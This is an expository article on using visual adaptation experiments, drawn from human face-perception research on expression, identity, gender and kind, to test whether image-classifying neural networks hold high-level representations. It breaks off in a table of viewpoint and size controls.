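# Testing neural vision models for high-level representations with visual adaptation

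## How an adaptation experiment works

Visual adaptation is a temporary change in a visual system's responses after exposure to a stimulus. For example, a person who has looked at an angry face for half a minute tends to find a neutral face less angry than before. Psychologists call this change in judgement an aftereffect. They have studied the aftereffects of simple features such as tilt since the 1930s, and more recently of faces, because they can use aftereffects to learn what the visual system represents without recording from the brain.

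An artificial neural network that classifies images may label photographs of angry people correctly because it represents anger, or because it detects patterns of edges and shading that usually accompany anger in its training photographs. One proposed way to tell which is to run an adaptation experiment on the network. The procedure comes from research on people.

### One trial

Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018) ran a fairly typical expression experiment in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*. They took a happy and a sad photograph of one actor and used morphing software to make 39 images in between. The result was a morph series, a set of 41 faces that change in equal steps from happy to sad. They marked about 50 pairs of matching points on the two photographs by hand so that features such as the mouth and brows lined up and the intermediate faces didn't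 look like double exposures.

In baseline blocks, the observer sees a blank grey screen before each face, then presses one key for "happy" or another for "sad". Psychologists call this task a forced choice because there is no key for "neither".

In an adaptation block, the observer keeps looking at a small cross while the adapter, one of the endpoint faces (say, the happy one), stays on the screen for 30 seconds. The screen goes blank for half a second, and then a test face from the series appears at half the adapter's height and width. It remains until the observer presses a key. After a one-second pause, the adapter returns for two seconds to keep its effect from fading, and the next test face follows. A block contains 110 trials, with eleven faces from the series each appearing ten times in random order. The observer gets no feedback.

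The experiment is tedious. Each of the six observers completed between 5,830 and 7,480 trials over about thirteen one-hour sessions. Two of the observers were also co-authors of the paper.

### From key presses to a boundary

For every test face the experimenter now has a proportion, the share of trials on which the observer answered "sad". Plotted against position in the morph series, the proportions rise from near zero at the happy end to near one at the sad end, steeply in the middle and gently at both ends. This S-shaped plot is the psychometric curve. The usual way to summarise it is to fit a logistic function. For a series that runs from 0 (happy) to 100 (angry), one can write it as

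P(angry) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

where x is the position of the test face, k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets where it lies along the series. Fitting means choosing the k and b that make the observer's actual answers most probable. When x equals b the exponent is zero and P is exactly one half, so b is the position at which the two answers are equally likely. That position is the category boundary, or in psychologists' language the point of subjective equality. Witthoft and colleagues placed nine of their eleven test faces near the middle of the series, where the curve is steep and each answer tells most about b, and one towards either end to pin down the flat parts.

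An example with invented numbers shows how this produces an aftereffect. Suppose an observer's baseline boundary is 50 and k is 0.2 throughout.

| Condition | Category boundary | Boundary shift | "Angry" answers to the face at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no adapter | 50 | – | 50% |
| After the happy endpoint (0) | 42 | 50 − 42 = +8 | 83% |
| After the angry endpoint (100) | 58 | 58 − 50 = +8 | 17% |

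The boundary shift measures the aftereffect in steps of the series and is positive when the boundary moves toward the adapter. Both adapters in the example therefore produce a shift of +8, although one moves the boundary down and the other moves it up.

After an observer adapts to an angry face, a neutral face looks less angry. The boundary moves toward anger because a face now has to contain more anger before the observer is undecided about it. Webster and MacLeod (2011), in *Visual adaptation and face perception*, describe this as nulling, in which a physical change toward the adapter cancels the perceptual shift away from it, as adding a little red cancels a green tinge in a light that used to look white.

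Real shifts can be larger. In *Temporal dynamics of face adaptation*, Gao, Pieller and colleagues (2022) used a series of 101 faces from an average female face (0) to an average male one (100). They subtracted each observer's baseline bias, so that 50 meant no aftereffect, and found a mean boundary of 63.3 after the male adapter and 37.8 after the female one, shifts of about 13 and 12 steps. They estimated the boundary with a staircase procedure instead of fitting a curve. When the observer answered "male", the next test face was more female, and when the observer answered "female", it was more male. The steps shrank from three levels to one, so the test faces ended up close to the point where the observer was undecided.

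Some experiments don't measure a boundary. In *Face Distortion Aftereffects in Personally Familiar, Famous, and Unfamiliar Faces*, Walton and Hills (2012) asked people whether faces with displaced eyes looked "odd". They measured the aftereffect as the drop in "odd" answers after people looked at an extremely distorted face for a minute. This drop shows that judgements changed, but it is harder to compare across experiments than the distance a boundary moves along a series.

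### Why a shift counts as evidence

Suppose the visual system contains two groups of cells. Group A's response equals the face's position in the series, so it is strongest at the angry endpoint. Group H's response equals 100 minus the position, so it is strongest at the happy endpoint. The observer answers "angry" whenever A responds more than H, so the boundary is at 50, where the two responses are equal.

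Viewing the angry endpoint for thirty seconds strongly activates group A and leaves group H inactive. If A then responds at 72% of its former strength, the boundary moves to where 0.72x = 100 − x, which is at about 58. Adapting to the happy endpoint weakens H instead and moves the boundary to about 42. These cells and their numbers are invented, like the table, and the brain is surely less tidy. But the example follows what Webster and MacLeod describe as the simplest conception of adaptation, in which exposure reduces the responses of the mechanisms that responded to the adapter and so shifts the balance of responses to whatever comes next.

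Changing the test faces makes the experiment useful as evidence. Suppose the adapter is an angry woman and the test faces show a man. If group A responds only to that woman, weakening it should not change judgements of the man. If the boundary for the man still moves, at least one mechanism that responded to the woman must also help in judging the man. In general, exposure changes the mechanisms that responded to the adapter, so any judgement that shifts must depend on some of those same mechanisms. Witthoft and colleagues quote a slogan that summarises this reasoning, "if it adapts, it's there". Vision scientists have used the reasoning to infer how the visual system codes colour, spatial detail and direction of motion.

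It remains open exactly what has adapted, because a photograph of a face has many properties at once. Low-level properties include the orientation, curvature, colour or contrast at a particular place in the image. High-level properties are ones that very different images can share, such as the emotion a face expresses, the identity of the person, or the kind of object shown, meaning a natural or artificial category such as dog or chair. For example, a broad grin in profile and a tight-lipped smile seen from the front both express happiness, though they have almost no edges in the same place. But any single angry face also has lowered brows, which are dark lines at certain angles and positions, and the mechanisms that respond to those lines adapt too.

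Adaptation at an early stage of vision can shift a high-level judgement. In an example from Webster and MacLeod, someone who stares at a suitable image for a minute and then closes their eyes will see a face. The adaptation happens in the light receptors of the retina, and later stages, including those that interpret the pattern as a face, only receive altered input. A shift in a high-level judgement that arises this way is called an inherited aftereffect. Because such aftereffects exist, a shifted boundary for anger does not by itself show that anything adapted to anger. Witthoft and colleagues halved the size of the test face, which is a partial safeguard because it disrupts the match between local features of the adapter and test. Showing the test face from a different viewpoint is a more demanding control. Even if a shift survives these controls, there are still philosophical questions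 about what the shared mechanism represents.

### Ruling out a change in how people answer

The boundary can also shift because the observer's responses change while their perception stays the same. After looking at a beaming face for half a minute, an observer might judge an ambiguous face to be less happy than the last one and press "sad", even though it looks exactly as it did before adaptation. The observer may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and respond accordingly.

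The main argument against this reading is the time course of aftereffects. They build up logarithmically with the duration of the adapter, so going from one second of exposure to two adds about as much as going from eight to sixteen. They decay exponentially, losing the same fraction of their remaining strength each second. *The timecourse of expression aftereffects* (2016) reports both patterns for facial expression. One second of adaptation was enough to produce an effect, and a significant aftereffect remained after an empty gap of 32 seconds between adapter and test.

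The minimum duration of an adapter is less settled. *Face identity and facial expression representations with adaptation paradigms* (2022), a review of the field, cites one experiment in which five seconds of exposure produced an expression aftereffect but half a second did not, and another in which 17 milliseconds of exposure to an angry face was enough.

Gao and colleagues studied the dynamics differently, by alternating a male and a female adapter. The two aftereffects cancelled out when each face was shown for four seconds or less, but at eight seconds per face, the last face seen began to dominate. From these results they estimated that the influence of past faces decays exponentially with a time constant of about 20 seconds, meaning that it falls to 37% of its starting value in that time. At that rate, about a fifth of an aftereffect would be left after 32 seconds. This fits the result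 for expression reasonably well, although the estimate comes from judgements of gender and varied widely between observers.

Simple aftereffects such as those of motion follow the same curves, which is why the time course is useful as a test. The 2022 review argues that if answers changed because of context or strategy, the durations of the adapter and the gap should make no difference, but they do make a difference. Rhodes, Jeffery and colleagues (2007), in *The timecourse of higher-level face aftereffects*, found the same pattern even in the part of the face aftereffect that survives a change of size. They concluded that the pattern rules out participants' guesses about the purpose of the experiment as an explanation. Researchers now check for this pattern when they find a new aftereffect. For example, *Emotional Actions Are Coded via Two Mechanisms* applies the test to body movements that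 convey emotion.

The argument works well against a fixed rule such as "answer the opposite of the adapter". It works less well against a strategy that weakens as the memory of the adapter fades, since that would also depend on the gap. The time course also doesn't show where in the visual system the change took place. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2012) point out that adaptation to faces and to orientation can build up and decay similarly whether or not the face adaptation is inherited from earlier visual stages.

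Response times give more information about decisions than choices alone. Witthoft and colleagues modelled each answer as a process in which the observer gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two bounds, one for each key. If adaptation altered only the evidence, the curves for choices and response times should shift along the morph series together. If the observer also came to need less evidence for one answer, that answer should come faster than the other even for the same face. The data showed both patterns. Observers became quicker overall, and were quickest when they chose the category opposite to the adapter. The study had only six observers, but each completed thousands of trials. The result suggests that an ordinary boundary shift combines a change in perception with a change in the threshold for answering, so the measured size of the shift is less reliable than the finding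 that it occurs.

### The parts of an artificial network

A network that processes images receives a picture as a grid of numbers, which record how bright each colour is at each point, and passes it through a series of stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, often many thousands of them. Every unit computes one number for the image, its activation, which corresponds to the response of a cell in the brain. The unit multiplies activations from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the products; in a very common design, a negative total becomes zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 1 has an activation of 0.5. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is −2.5, so the activation is 0.

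The weights come from training, in which a program runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

A network trained to name objects has no output for "happy" or "angry", so the experimenter adds a readout, which serves the same purpose as the observer's two keys. The readout is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. It computes a weighted sum of those activations and converts the sum into a probability of "angry". Running the whole morph series through the network gives a probability for each face, and these are analysed as described above, with the same curve and boundary. If the two groups of cells in the earlier example were two units, a readout with a weight of 1 on A and −1 on H could make the observer's choice between the two expressions. Training the readout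 beforehand and then keeping it fixed also avoids the difficulty that Witthoft and colleagues found in people, because a fixed readout has no threshold that could drift during the exposure.

In machine learning, "adaptation" often means retraining, which changes a network's weights lastingly. For example, engineers might take a network that has learned from photographs and train it further until it can handle drawings. (An "adapter" in that field can be a small trainable add-on to a network, whereas in a vision experiment it is a stimulus, such as a face on a screen.) Adaptation in the sense used for vision temporarily lowers the activations of recently active units without changing the weights, and the network's original responses return after enough rest. An ordinary image network produces the same activations for a test face whether the previous input was a blank screen or a long series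 of angry faces, so researchers must give it some trace of its recent inputs before they can measure an aftereffect.

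## Emotion, identity and kind in human adaptation experiments

People's visual systems keep such a trace without help from the experimenter, and psychologists have used it to study several high-level properties. Many experiments have examined the identity of a face and the emotion it expresses. There is much less evidence on kind, and most of it is indirect.

### Identity and the anti-face

The best-known experiment on identity dates from 2001, when David Leopold and colleagues published what Ross and Palmeri (2016), in *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects*, call a classic. Leopold's group averaged three-dimensional scans of 200 people to make a face that belonged to nobody. Any real face differs from this average in its own way, for example by having a longer chin and wider-set eyes, and a computer can weaken, exaggerate or reverse the differences.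 If a is the average face and f is one person's face, each written as a long list of numbers for shape and colouring, then the faces

a + s(f − a)

all lie on one line through the average. The number s is the identity strength. At s = 1 the formula gives the person's own face, at s = 0 the average, and at s = 0.35 a weak likeness. Negative values give an anti-face, which has a short chin if the person has a long one. An anti-face doesn't look odd. It looks like an ordinary photograph of somebody else.

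Nine observers learned to recognise four people, whom Ross and Palmeri call Adam, Jim, John and Henry. On each trial they saw a face for a fifth of a second and pressed one of four buttons to say who it was. Without an adapter, the threshold (the midpoint of the rise from guessing to reliable recognition) was an identity strength of 0.11. When shown the average face, they could only guess and were right a quarter of the time.

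Observers then looked at an anti-face with a strength of −0.8 for five seconds before each test face. After anti-Adam, the threshold for recognising Adam fell by 0.125, to slightly on the anti-Adam side of the average face. Observers gave the average face the matching name on more than 60% of trials, even though it had none of that person's distinctive features. After anti-Jim, they became worse at recognising a weak version of Adam's face because the adapter biased their answers toward Jim.

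Several checks count against explaining this as a general effect of staring at faces or as a learned association. Adapting to the average face for five seconds lowered thresholds only about a fifth as much as adapting to an anti-face. Because observers might have learned which anti-face went with which person, the researchers mixed in anti-faces of strangers. They later questioned the seven observers they could still reach, and none had worked out the pairing. The observers had each practised for about twenty hours, but eight newcomers with less than an hour's exposure to the faces also showed the effect, giving the average face the matching name on 45% of trials. The aftereffect also persisted when an eye movement between adapter and test shifted the image by up to six degrees on the retina. *Face Adaptation Effects*, a review, lists several later replications and variations.

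Two observers repeated the task with every face upside down. They were much worse at recognising the faces, as people usually are when faces are inverted, but the aftereffect was about as strong as before. If the aftereffect came only from mechanisms specialised for recognising upright faces, inversion should have weakened it.

Observers in the anti-Adam condition had not been looking at Adam, so the exposure can't have tired a mechanism that responds only to Adam. It must have changed mechanisms that code how faces vary in shape and colouring, and this change altered who the next face appeared to be.

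### An average face or a store of examples

Leopold's group concluded that the visual system codes each face by its difference from an average, which is called average-based coding (psychologists usually say "norm-based"). In the version that Webster and MacLeod describe, a face's direction from the average determines its character, and its distance determines how distinctive it is. That would explain why caricatures are so recognisable, since a caricature keeps the direction and increases the distance.

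A simple mechanism could produce this effect if each dimension along which faces vary, such as eye height, had two opposed groups of cells, like the happy and angry groups in the earlier example. The average face excites both groups equally, and after exposure to a face with high eyes it appears to have low ones. If this happens along every dimension at once, the average face appears to have features opposite to the adapter's, so after exposure to anti-Adam it looks like Adam. This account also predicts that adapting to the average face should have very little effect, because it leaves the two groups in balance. Leopold's control fits this prediction, and *Face identity and facial expression representations with adaptation paradigms* describes an experiment with distorted faces in which adapting to the undistorted original did not change perception.

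In the rival account, example-based (or "exemplar-based") coding, the visual system stores many individual faces it has seen and represents a new one by its similarity to each of them, without using an average. Adaptation weakens the stored examples that resemble the adapter. Many researchers expected this to push perception away from the adapter in every direction, with no special role for the line through the average.

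Gillian Rhodes and Linda Jeffery controlled for this by comparing two adapters that were equally different from the target face, one on the opposite side of the average from the target and one off to the side. Observers' thresholds were lower for faces on the line that passed through the average. Many researchers took this as proof that the brain uses an average face as a reference.

Ross, Deroche and Palmeri (2014), in *Not Just the Norm*, tested that intuition by building the models as small three-layer networks. The first layer gave a face's position in a space of many dimensions, and the last learned to name the four people. Only the middle layer differed between models. It held stored examples, opposed pairs of pools like the two groups of cells above, or units of an older average-based design that respond to a face's direction and distance from the average. To simulate adaptation, the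 researchers temporarily lowered each middle unit's maximum response according to how similar the unit was to the adapter.

All three models reproduced Leopold's result. The example-based and opposed-pool models also reproduced the result of Rhodes and Jeffery. The older average-based model did not, although that experiment was supposed to support average-based models. Ross and Palmeri report that these outcomes held across a wide range of settings, except those that produced no aftereffect.

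The intuition fails because it comes from drawings with one or two dimensions, where an example that responds only to nearby faces covers a small stretch of a line. Face space probably has dozens of dimensions, and there the stored examples must respond fairly broadly to be useful. Real faces also cluster around the average. An adapter's effect therefore depends on where it sits relative to the whole cluster, and the model behaves as if it stored the average, although no unit represents it.

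Some later evidence does favour an average. In a conference abstract, *Coding Facial Identity*, Jeffery, Burton and colleagues (2016) report that aftereffects rose sharply and then levelled off as adapters became more extreme, which they take to exclude narrowly tuned channels. In a second experiment, alternating adapters from opposite ends of an identity line widened the range of faces that observers accepted as the average, and adapting to the average itself narrowed that range. Opposed pools alone can't produce both changes, so the researchers proposed an extra channel tuned to the average. Their argument against narrow tuning doesn't clearly apply to Ross and Palmeri's examples, which are broadly tuned.

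Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the same data on age aftereffects. *Adding Years to Your Life (or at Least Looking Like It)* reported that adapting to old faces made faces of all ages look younger, as average-based coding predicts. Storrs (2015), in *Facial Age Aftereffects Provide Some Evidence for Local Repulsion*, objected that the original analysis had fitted only straight lines. She fitted a curve in which faces older than the adapter look older and faces younger than it look younger, and it fitted as well as or better than the straight line in every condition. O'Neil, Mac and colleagues (2015), in *Model Fitting Versus Curve Fitting*, replied that her curves had taken on implausible values that were inconsistent across adapters, and that with sensible limits both analyses favoured their original interpretation. I think O'Neil's group has the stronger argument, but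 it's hard to be confident in a conclusion that depends on which curves are allowed.

### Emotion across photographs and people

Christopher Fox and Jason Barton published the central experiment on emotion in 2007. They kept the test faces the same and varied the adapter. The photograph from which they had made the morph series produced a strong aftereffect. A different photograph of the same person with the same expression produced one just as strong, so the effect didn't depend on one particular image. Photographs of other people with that expression, whether men or women, produced a smaller but still significant aftereffect. Words, sounds and non-face images that conveyed the emotion produced no significant aftereffect.

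Angry faces produced an aftereffect, but words and sounds produced no significant one. If observers pressed "happy" more often merely because they had been thinking about anger, the word should have had some effect too. The contrast suggests that the aftereffect needs an angry face and not just the idea of anger, although a non-significant result can't exclude a small effect.

Fox and Barton explained the intermediate result for other people's faces with two representations of expression, one specific to a person and one common to everyone. An adapter showing the same person engages both, while an adapter showing a different person engages only the common one. In his 2008 thesis, *Face perception*, Fox adds that the expression aftereffect transfers only partly from one person to another, but the identity aftereffect transfers fully from one expression to another.

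But different people's smiles usually differ in shape too, so the loss might have nothing to do with identity. In *The Change of Expression Configuration Affects Identity-Dependent Expression Aftereffect*, Song, Shinomori and colleagues (2015) varied identity separately from configuration, the arrangement of features that conveys an emotion, such as an open-mouthed or closed-mouthed smile. Sixteen observers saw an adapter for four seconds and then a test face for a fifth of a second. The adapter showed either the person in the test faces or someone else, with the same configuration or a different one.

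The table gives the aftereffects as percentages of the morph series. Each transfer ratio, calculated here from those figures, is the aftereffect when adapter and test differ divided by the aftereffect when they match.

| Adapter compared with test faces | Happy–angry | Transfer ratio | Disgusted–surprised | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same configuration | 17.26 | – | 13.94 | – |
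| Same person, different configuration | 7.41 | 0.43 | 9.08 | 0.65 |
| Different person, same configuration | 3.81 | 0.22 | 3.65 | 0.26 |
| Different person, different configuration | 3.54 | 0.21 | 4.18 | 0.30 |

Song and colleagues measured these aftereffects as the distance between the boundary after one adapter and the boundary after its opposite, so 17.26 corresponds to an average shift of only about 8.6 from a baseline between the two boundaries.

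Changing the person reduced the aftereffect even when the configuration stayed the same, so differently shaped smiles can't explain the whole loss. Song and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ellamil and colleagues, who found a weaker aftereffect when artificial faces had the same underlying expression but different textures and contours. Within one person, changing the configuration roughly halved the aftereffect. Fox and Barton found no such loss with a second photograph, but their two photographs showed much the same expression, while Song and colleagues deliberately chose different ones.

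In all the different-person conditions, the aftereffect was between a fifth and a third the size of the matched aftereffect. This remaining aftereffect is the best candidate for adaptation to emotion itself. The ratio may understate it, because the matched adapters were the same photographs used to make the test faces, and adaptation to their low-level properties could have inflated the matched aftereffect. The exact ratios may also partly depend on the two faces chosen, since each series had only one "different person".

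The evidence that this remaining aftereffect doesn't depend on configuration is weaker. The two different-person conditions gave nearly equal aftereffects, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison had very little statistical power. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which twenty observers adapted to line drawings of happy and sad faces and judged photographs. The aftereffect was 2.89% for drawings with a strongly curved mouth and 2.60% for those with a slightly curved one. A simple curve can shift judgements of expression on its own, so these results don't show that emotion alone was responsible.

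Skinner and Benton applied the anti-face method to emotion in *Anti-Expression Aftereffects Reveal Prototype-Referenced Coding of Facial Expressions*. An anti-expression reverses the way an expression departs from the average face. If fear raises the brows and widens the eyes, anti-fear lowers the brows and narrows the eyes. After adapting to one of six anti-expressions, people saw the average face and chose which of six emotions it showed. They most often chose the emotion whose anti-expression they had adapted to, so anti-fear made the average face look afraid. The effect was smaller when the anti-expression was weaker.

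Skinner and Benton took this as evidence that expressions, too, are coded relative to an average, though Ross and Palmeri's simulations are a reason for caution about that inference. The experiment also complicates the claim that emotion adapts, because an anti-expression shifts which emotion people see next even though, as Song and colleagues point out, it doesn't convey an emotion of its own. This suggests that at least part of an ordinary expression aftereffect comes from the arrangement of the features.

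### Bodies and objects as adapters

An adapter that isn't a face shares very little shape with the test face. If it still shifts judgements of that face, the cause is more likely to be adaptation to a property such as gender or emotion than adaptation to shape. The experiments so far have produced conflicting results.

In *A hierarchical model of social perception*, Teufel, Westlake and colleagues (2019) tested whether the visual system combines face and body before or after the stage that adapts. They used a known illusion in which people often mistake a disgusted face for an angry one when it sits on an angry body. If the visual system combines face and body before that stage, such a face should act as an angry adapter, and if it combines them later, the face should act as a disgusted adapter. In the first of four studies, 24 observers judged faces on a series from angry to disgusted after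 seeing many different disgusted faces on angry or disgusted bodies. The body changed how they categorised the faces but not the aftereffect, which followed the expression on the face even when observers reported a different emotion. The later studies, one of which used angry faces, gave the same result.

Ghuman, McDaniel and Martin reported in 2010 that adapting to a body with no visible face shifted observers' judgements of the gender and identity of faces shown afterwards. The shift grew with exposure time in the same way as ordinary aftereffects.

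| | Ghuman and colleagues | Teufel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A body without a face | A disgusted or angry face on a matching or conflicting body |
| Judgement | Gender and identity of a face | Emotion of a face |
| Result | The body shifted the judgement | The body made no difference to the aftereffect |

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Seeing a body without a face may activate mechanisms for facial gender or identity, even if a body does not change the adaptation produced by a visible face's expression. It is also plausible that build, which is fairly stable, is more closely linked to gender and identity than a passing posture is to expression, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

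Javadi and Wee (2012), in *Cross-Category Adaptation*, used adapters that showed no people. They collected 49 objects associated with women, such as high heels, and 49 associated with men, such as electric shavers. On each trial an observer saw five or six objects from one set over six seconds, then a face for a quarter of a second, and judged whether the face was male or female. Fifteen observers had to memorise the objects, and another fifteen only had to count them.

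Objects associated with one gender made ambiguous faces look more like the other. In the memorising group, this happened for the neutral, moderately male and moderately female faces, and a five-second delay didn't significantly weaken it. In the counting group, the effect was significant only for the neutral face without the delay. Javadi and Wee compared percentages of "male" answers without estimating a boundary, so the size of the effect is difficult to compare with the shifts for emotion.

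Javadi and Wee argue that observers who guessed the purpose of the experiment would have given answers that agreed with the objects, but the answers went the other way. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a habit of answering by contrast with whatever came before. Such a habit would also fit the longer-lasting effect in the memorising group, since those observers had reason to keep the objects in mind. Javadi and Wee also didn't match the low-level properties of the two sets, and only checked afterwards that their colours were similar.

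Their result is also hard to reconcile with others. They cite an experiment in which adapting to male or female hands changed judgements of hands but not of faces, and adapting to faces didn't change judgements of hands. It would be strange if a shaver adapted the mechanism for the gender of faces and a man's hand did not. They also describe an experiment in which tones in the pitch range of male speech had the opposite effect to adaptation, making neutral faces look more masculine. This is priming, a shift toward the earlier stimulus. The object aftereffect is interesting, but two groups of fifteen are a weak basis for concluding that the visual system has cells for gender in general. If something high-level did adapt, it was an association with gender, and nothing in the experiment required observers to see a shaver and a razor as the same kind of object.

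### Kind

A direct experiment on kind would resemble the ones on emotion. Observers might look at dogs and then judge animals on a morph series from dog to cat. A shift in the boundary wouldn't be enough to show adaptation to kind, because dogs tend to have longer muzzles than cats and observers might have adapted to muzzle length instead. The adapting images would have to show things of the same kind that differ in shape as much as possible, such as a bar stool and an armchair. Most of the existing evidence comes from experiments with other purposes.

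Some of the evidence comes from contingent aftereffects, in which people adapt to two sorts of stimuli in opposite directions at the same time. In 2008, Little and colleagues adapted people to human faces altered in one direction and monkey faces altered in the other, and found separate aftereffects for the two. If exactly the same mechanisms had processed both, the effects of the opposite adapters should have cancelled out, as those of Gao and colleagues' male and female faces did when the faces alternated quickly. So the mechanisms for human and monkey faces must be at least partly separate.

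Human and monkey faces differ in shape as well as kind, so separate mechanisms tuned to shape would produce the same result. Javadi and Wee cite an experiment in which researchers induced opposite aftereffects in upright and inverted human faces, which belong to the same kind. They also cite opposite aftereffects for two individual people. Contingent aftereffects can therefore occur without a difference of kind, so the species result doesn't show whether the mechanisms are tuned to kind or to shape.

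Failures of transfer have the same weakness. The gender aftereffect didn't transfer between hands and faces, and Javadi and Wee mention a viewpoint aftereffect that didn't transfer between faces, cars and bent-wire shapes. These results suggest that the visual system handles different kinds of object partly separately, but the objects also differ greatly in shape.

Researchers can use training to create a category while controlling the shapes. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* compared an untrained group with people who had learned to sort faces that varied along two morph dimensions, only one of which mattered for the categories. If learning a category gave the visual system a new dimension for it, the trained group's aftereffects should have revealed one. The pattern across three experiments instead suggested that training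 had strengthened the existing average-based coding of identity, so people apparently learned to classify by a property without acquiring a new visual dimension for it. These were artificial categories of faces, so the result is only weak evidence about categories such as dogs or chairs.

Experiments with scenes come closer to testing adaptation to everyday kinds. Greene and Oliva reported in 2010 that people adapt to global properties of a scene, such as how open it is. The aftereffects persisted when the test image appeared well away from the adapted part of the visual field, so local adaptation alone couldn't explain them. Adapting to a global property also changed how people sorted scenes into basic categories of place. Fields are usually open and forests closed, so a change in perceived openness can move the boundary between them. People in that experiment judged what kind of place they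 saw, but they had adapted to a property of the layout that usually goes with that kind.

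## Local image features and the viewpoint test

In the scene experiments, adapting to openness shifted people's judgements of what kind of scene they were seeing. Adapting to a much simpler property, the curve of a single line, can similarly shift judgements of facial expression.

### A curve that changes an expression

Xu, Dayan and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptation across the Cortical Hierarchy*, drew cartoon faces from a circle, two dots and a curve for the mouth, and varied only the mouth, from a frown to a smile. Observers kept their eyes on a small cross while an adapter appeared to one side of it for 30 seconds, then judged test faces that flashed in the same place as the adapter for a tenth of a second. The adapter was either the saddest face or its downturned mouth alone. After either adapter, the test faces looked happier, though the mouth alone had a smaller effect than the whole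 face.

Observers could have reported only which way the mouth curved. To check, the researchers sometimes used the saddest face, turned upside down, as the test face. Its mouth then curves like a smile, but the face still looks sad. Observers called it happy less than 5% of the time, so they were judging the expression.

The upside-down face was also used as an adapter. Its sad expression and its smile-shaped mouth should push judgements in opposite directions. After looking at it, observers called fewer upright faces happy, as they would after adapting to a smile, so the curve of the mouth had a stronger influence than the expression.

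In a cartoon face, only the mouth conveys the expression, so Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs. The downturned curve still made faces look happier, but the effect was smaller. An upturned curve had the opposite effect, so the curve wasn't just drawing attention to the mouth.

They then moved the curve down by 0.9 degrees of visual angle, to 0.2 degrees below the edge of the face. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length, and these faces were three degrees tall.) There, downturned and upturned curves no longer had measurably different effects. We would expect this result if the adaptation took place early in vision, where each cell responds only to a small patch of the image.

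More surprisingly, whole photographed faces also stopped producing an aftereffect when they appeared just below the test faces. Xu and colleagues concluded that expression aftereffects in general depend on position. But each experiment had only four observers, and Leopold's identity aftereffect persisted despite a six-degree shift, so the conclusion may not extend to every face aftereffect.

One of their results suggests that the curve of the mouth does not explain the whole expression aftereffect. A photograph of a sad face changed judgements of expression but did not significantly change judgements of whether a plain line curved up or down. A drawn curve with the same contrast as the photographed mouth greatly changed the judgements of the line. The photograph must therefore have adapted something besides the mechanisms for simple curves, though it could still have adapted mechanisms for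 other local features, such as the brows or the shading around the eyes.

Dickinson and Badcock (2013), in *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system*, tested whether a local aftereffect is large enough to explain a change in perceived emotion. They altered a photograph of a neutral face by bending only the mouth, so that each half sloped up or down from the centre. The two adapters were a face with a 15-degree upward slope, which looked very happy, and one with a 15-degree downward slope, which looked very sad. Four observers judged whether each of nine test faces, with slopes from −8 to +8 degrees, was happy or sad.

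The researchers then cut the mouth out of the photograph and turned it on its side, and observers judged which way it bent. In a third version, the two halves of the mouth sloped in line with each other, forming a straight, tilted mouth, and observers judged which way it leaned. If observers had adapted to emotion as well as to the lines, the aftereffect should have been larger for the faces than for the isolated mouths, but all three aftereffects were about the same size.

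Dickinson and Badcock also filtered the images to keep only fine or only coarse detail. The tilt aftereffect, in which a vertical line appears to lean away from a tilted line seen just before it, is stronger when adapter and test have the same level of detail. Averaged over the three types of image, the boundaries measured after the two adapters differed by 5.55 degrees when the level of detail matched and by 2.42 degrees when it did not. The aftereffect depended on detail in the same way for faces as for isolated mouths, which suggests that one early mechanism produced all three aftereffects.

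This is good evidence that a local aftereffect can be sufficient, but weaker evidence that ordinary expression aftereffects contain nothing else. The happy and sad faces differed only at the mouth, whereas real expressions change much of the face. With only four observers, a modest extra effect of emotion would have been easy to miss. The adapters appeared for only 0.16 seconds, compared with many seconds in most of the experiments described so far. The researchers never adapted people to an isolated mouth and then tested them on a face, so their argument depends on the aftereffects matching in size.

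### How a later judgement inherits an aftereffect

Inheritance is easiest to follow with numbers. In the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, many cells respond best to edges at one orientation within one small patch of the view. Each cell also responds, less strongly, to similar orientations, so any edge activates several groups at once. On the account that Dickinson and Badcock favour, the perceived orientation depends on the balance of responses across all the groups. A weighted average is a simple version of this:

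perceived slope = sum of (response × preferred slope) / sum of responses

Suppose five groups respond to the patch where the right half of a mouth appears. The table gives their responses to a level edge before and after the observer looks at a smile whose right half slopes up at 15 degrees. The numbers are invented.

| Preferred slope | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° | Perceived slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
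| Response before adaptation | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0° |
| Response after the smile | 20 | 60 | 90 | 48 | 18 | −1° |

The smile activates the 15-degree group most, so that group weakens most and its neighbours weaken a little. The responses now favour downward slopes, and their average is −240/236, or about −1 degree. A level edge therefore appears to slope down slightly towards the corner of the mouth.

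The mirror image of this happens in the patch for the left half, so a straight mouth appears to have both corners slightly down. Mechanisms at a later stage classify the expression from that apparent shape, and a slightly downturned mouth counts as sad, so the neutral face looks sad. The mouth now needs roughly one degree of smile for the face to look neutral. The boundary has moved toward the happy adapter, and the experimenter records an ordinary expression aftereffect, even though the mechanisms for expression have not changed.

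Dickinson and Badcock call the pattern of these small tilts across the image a tilt aftereffect field. Such a field can distort any extended shape. They describe an older experiment in which Blakemore and Over had people look at a grating of curved lines. A straight vertical line later appeared to curve the other way if people had repeatedly moved their gaze along the horizontal midline, but still looked straight if they had moved it along the vertical midline. Vertical scanning exposes each patch of the retina equally to left-leaning and right-leaning edges, so the local tilts cancel out. The observers saw the same curves in both cases, so the apparent adaptation to curvature was consistent with local adaptation to tilt.

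### What each change removes

The usual control is to change the adapter so that its local features no longer match those of the test face, while keeping the high-level property the same. If the boundary still moves, the mismatched features can't be responsible, but any features that still match could be.

| Change between adapter and test | What stops matching | What can still match |
|---|---|---|
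| Position | The patch of retina on which each feature falls | The entire pattern, in a different place |
| Size | The position of most features and the fineness of detail | The slope of every edge and the overall layout |
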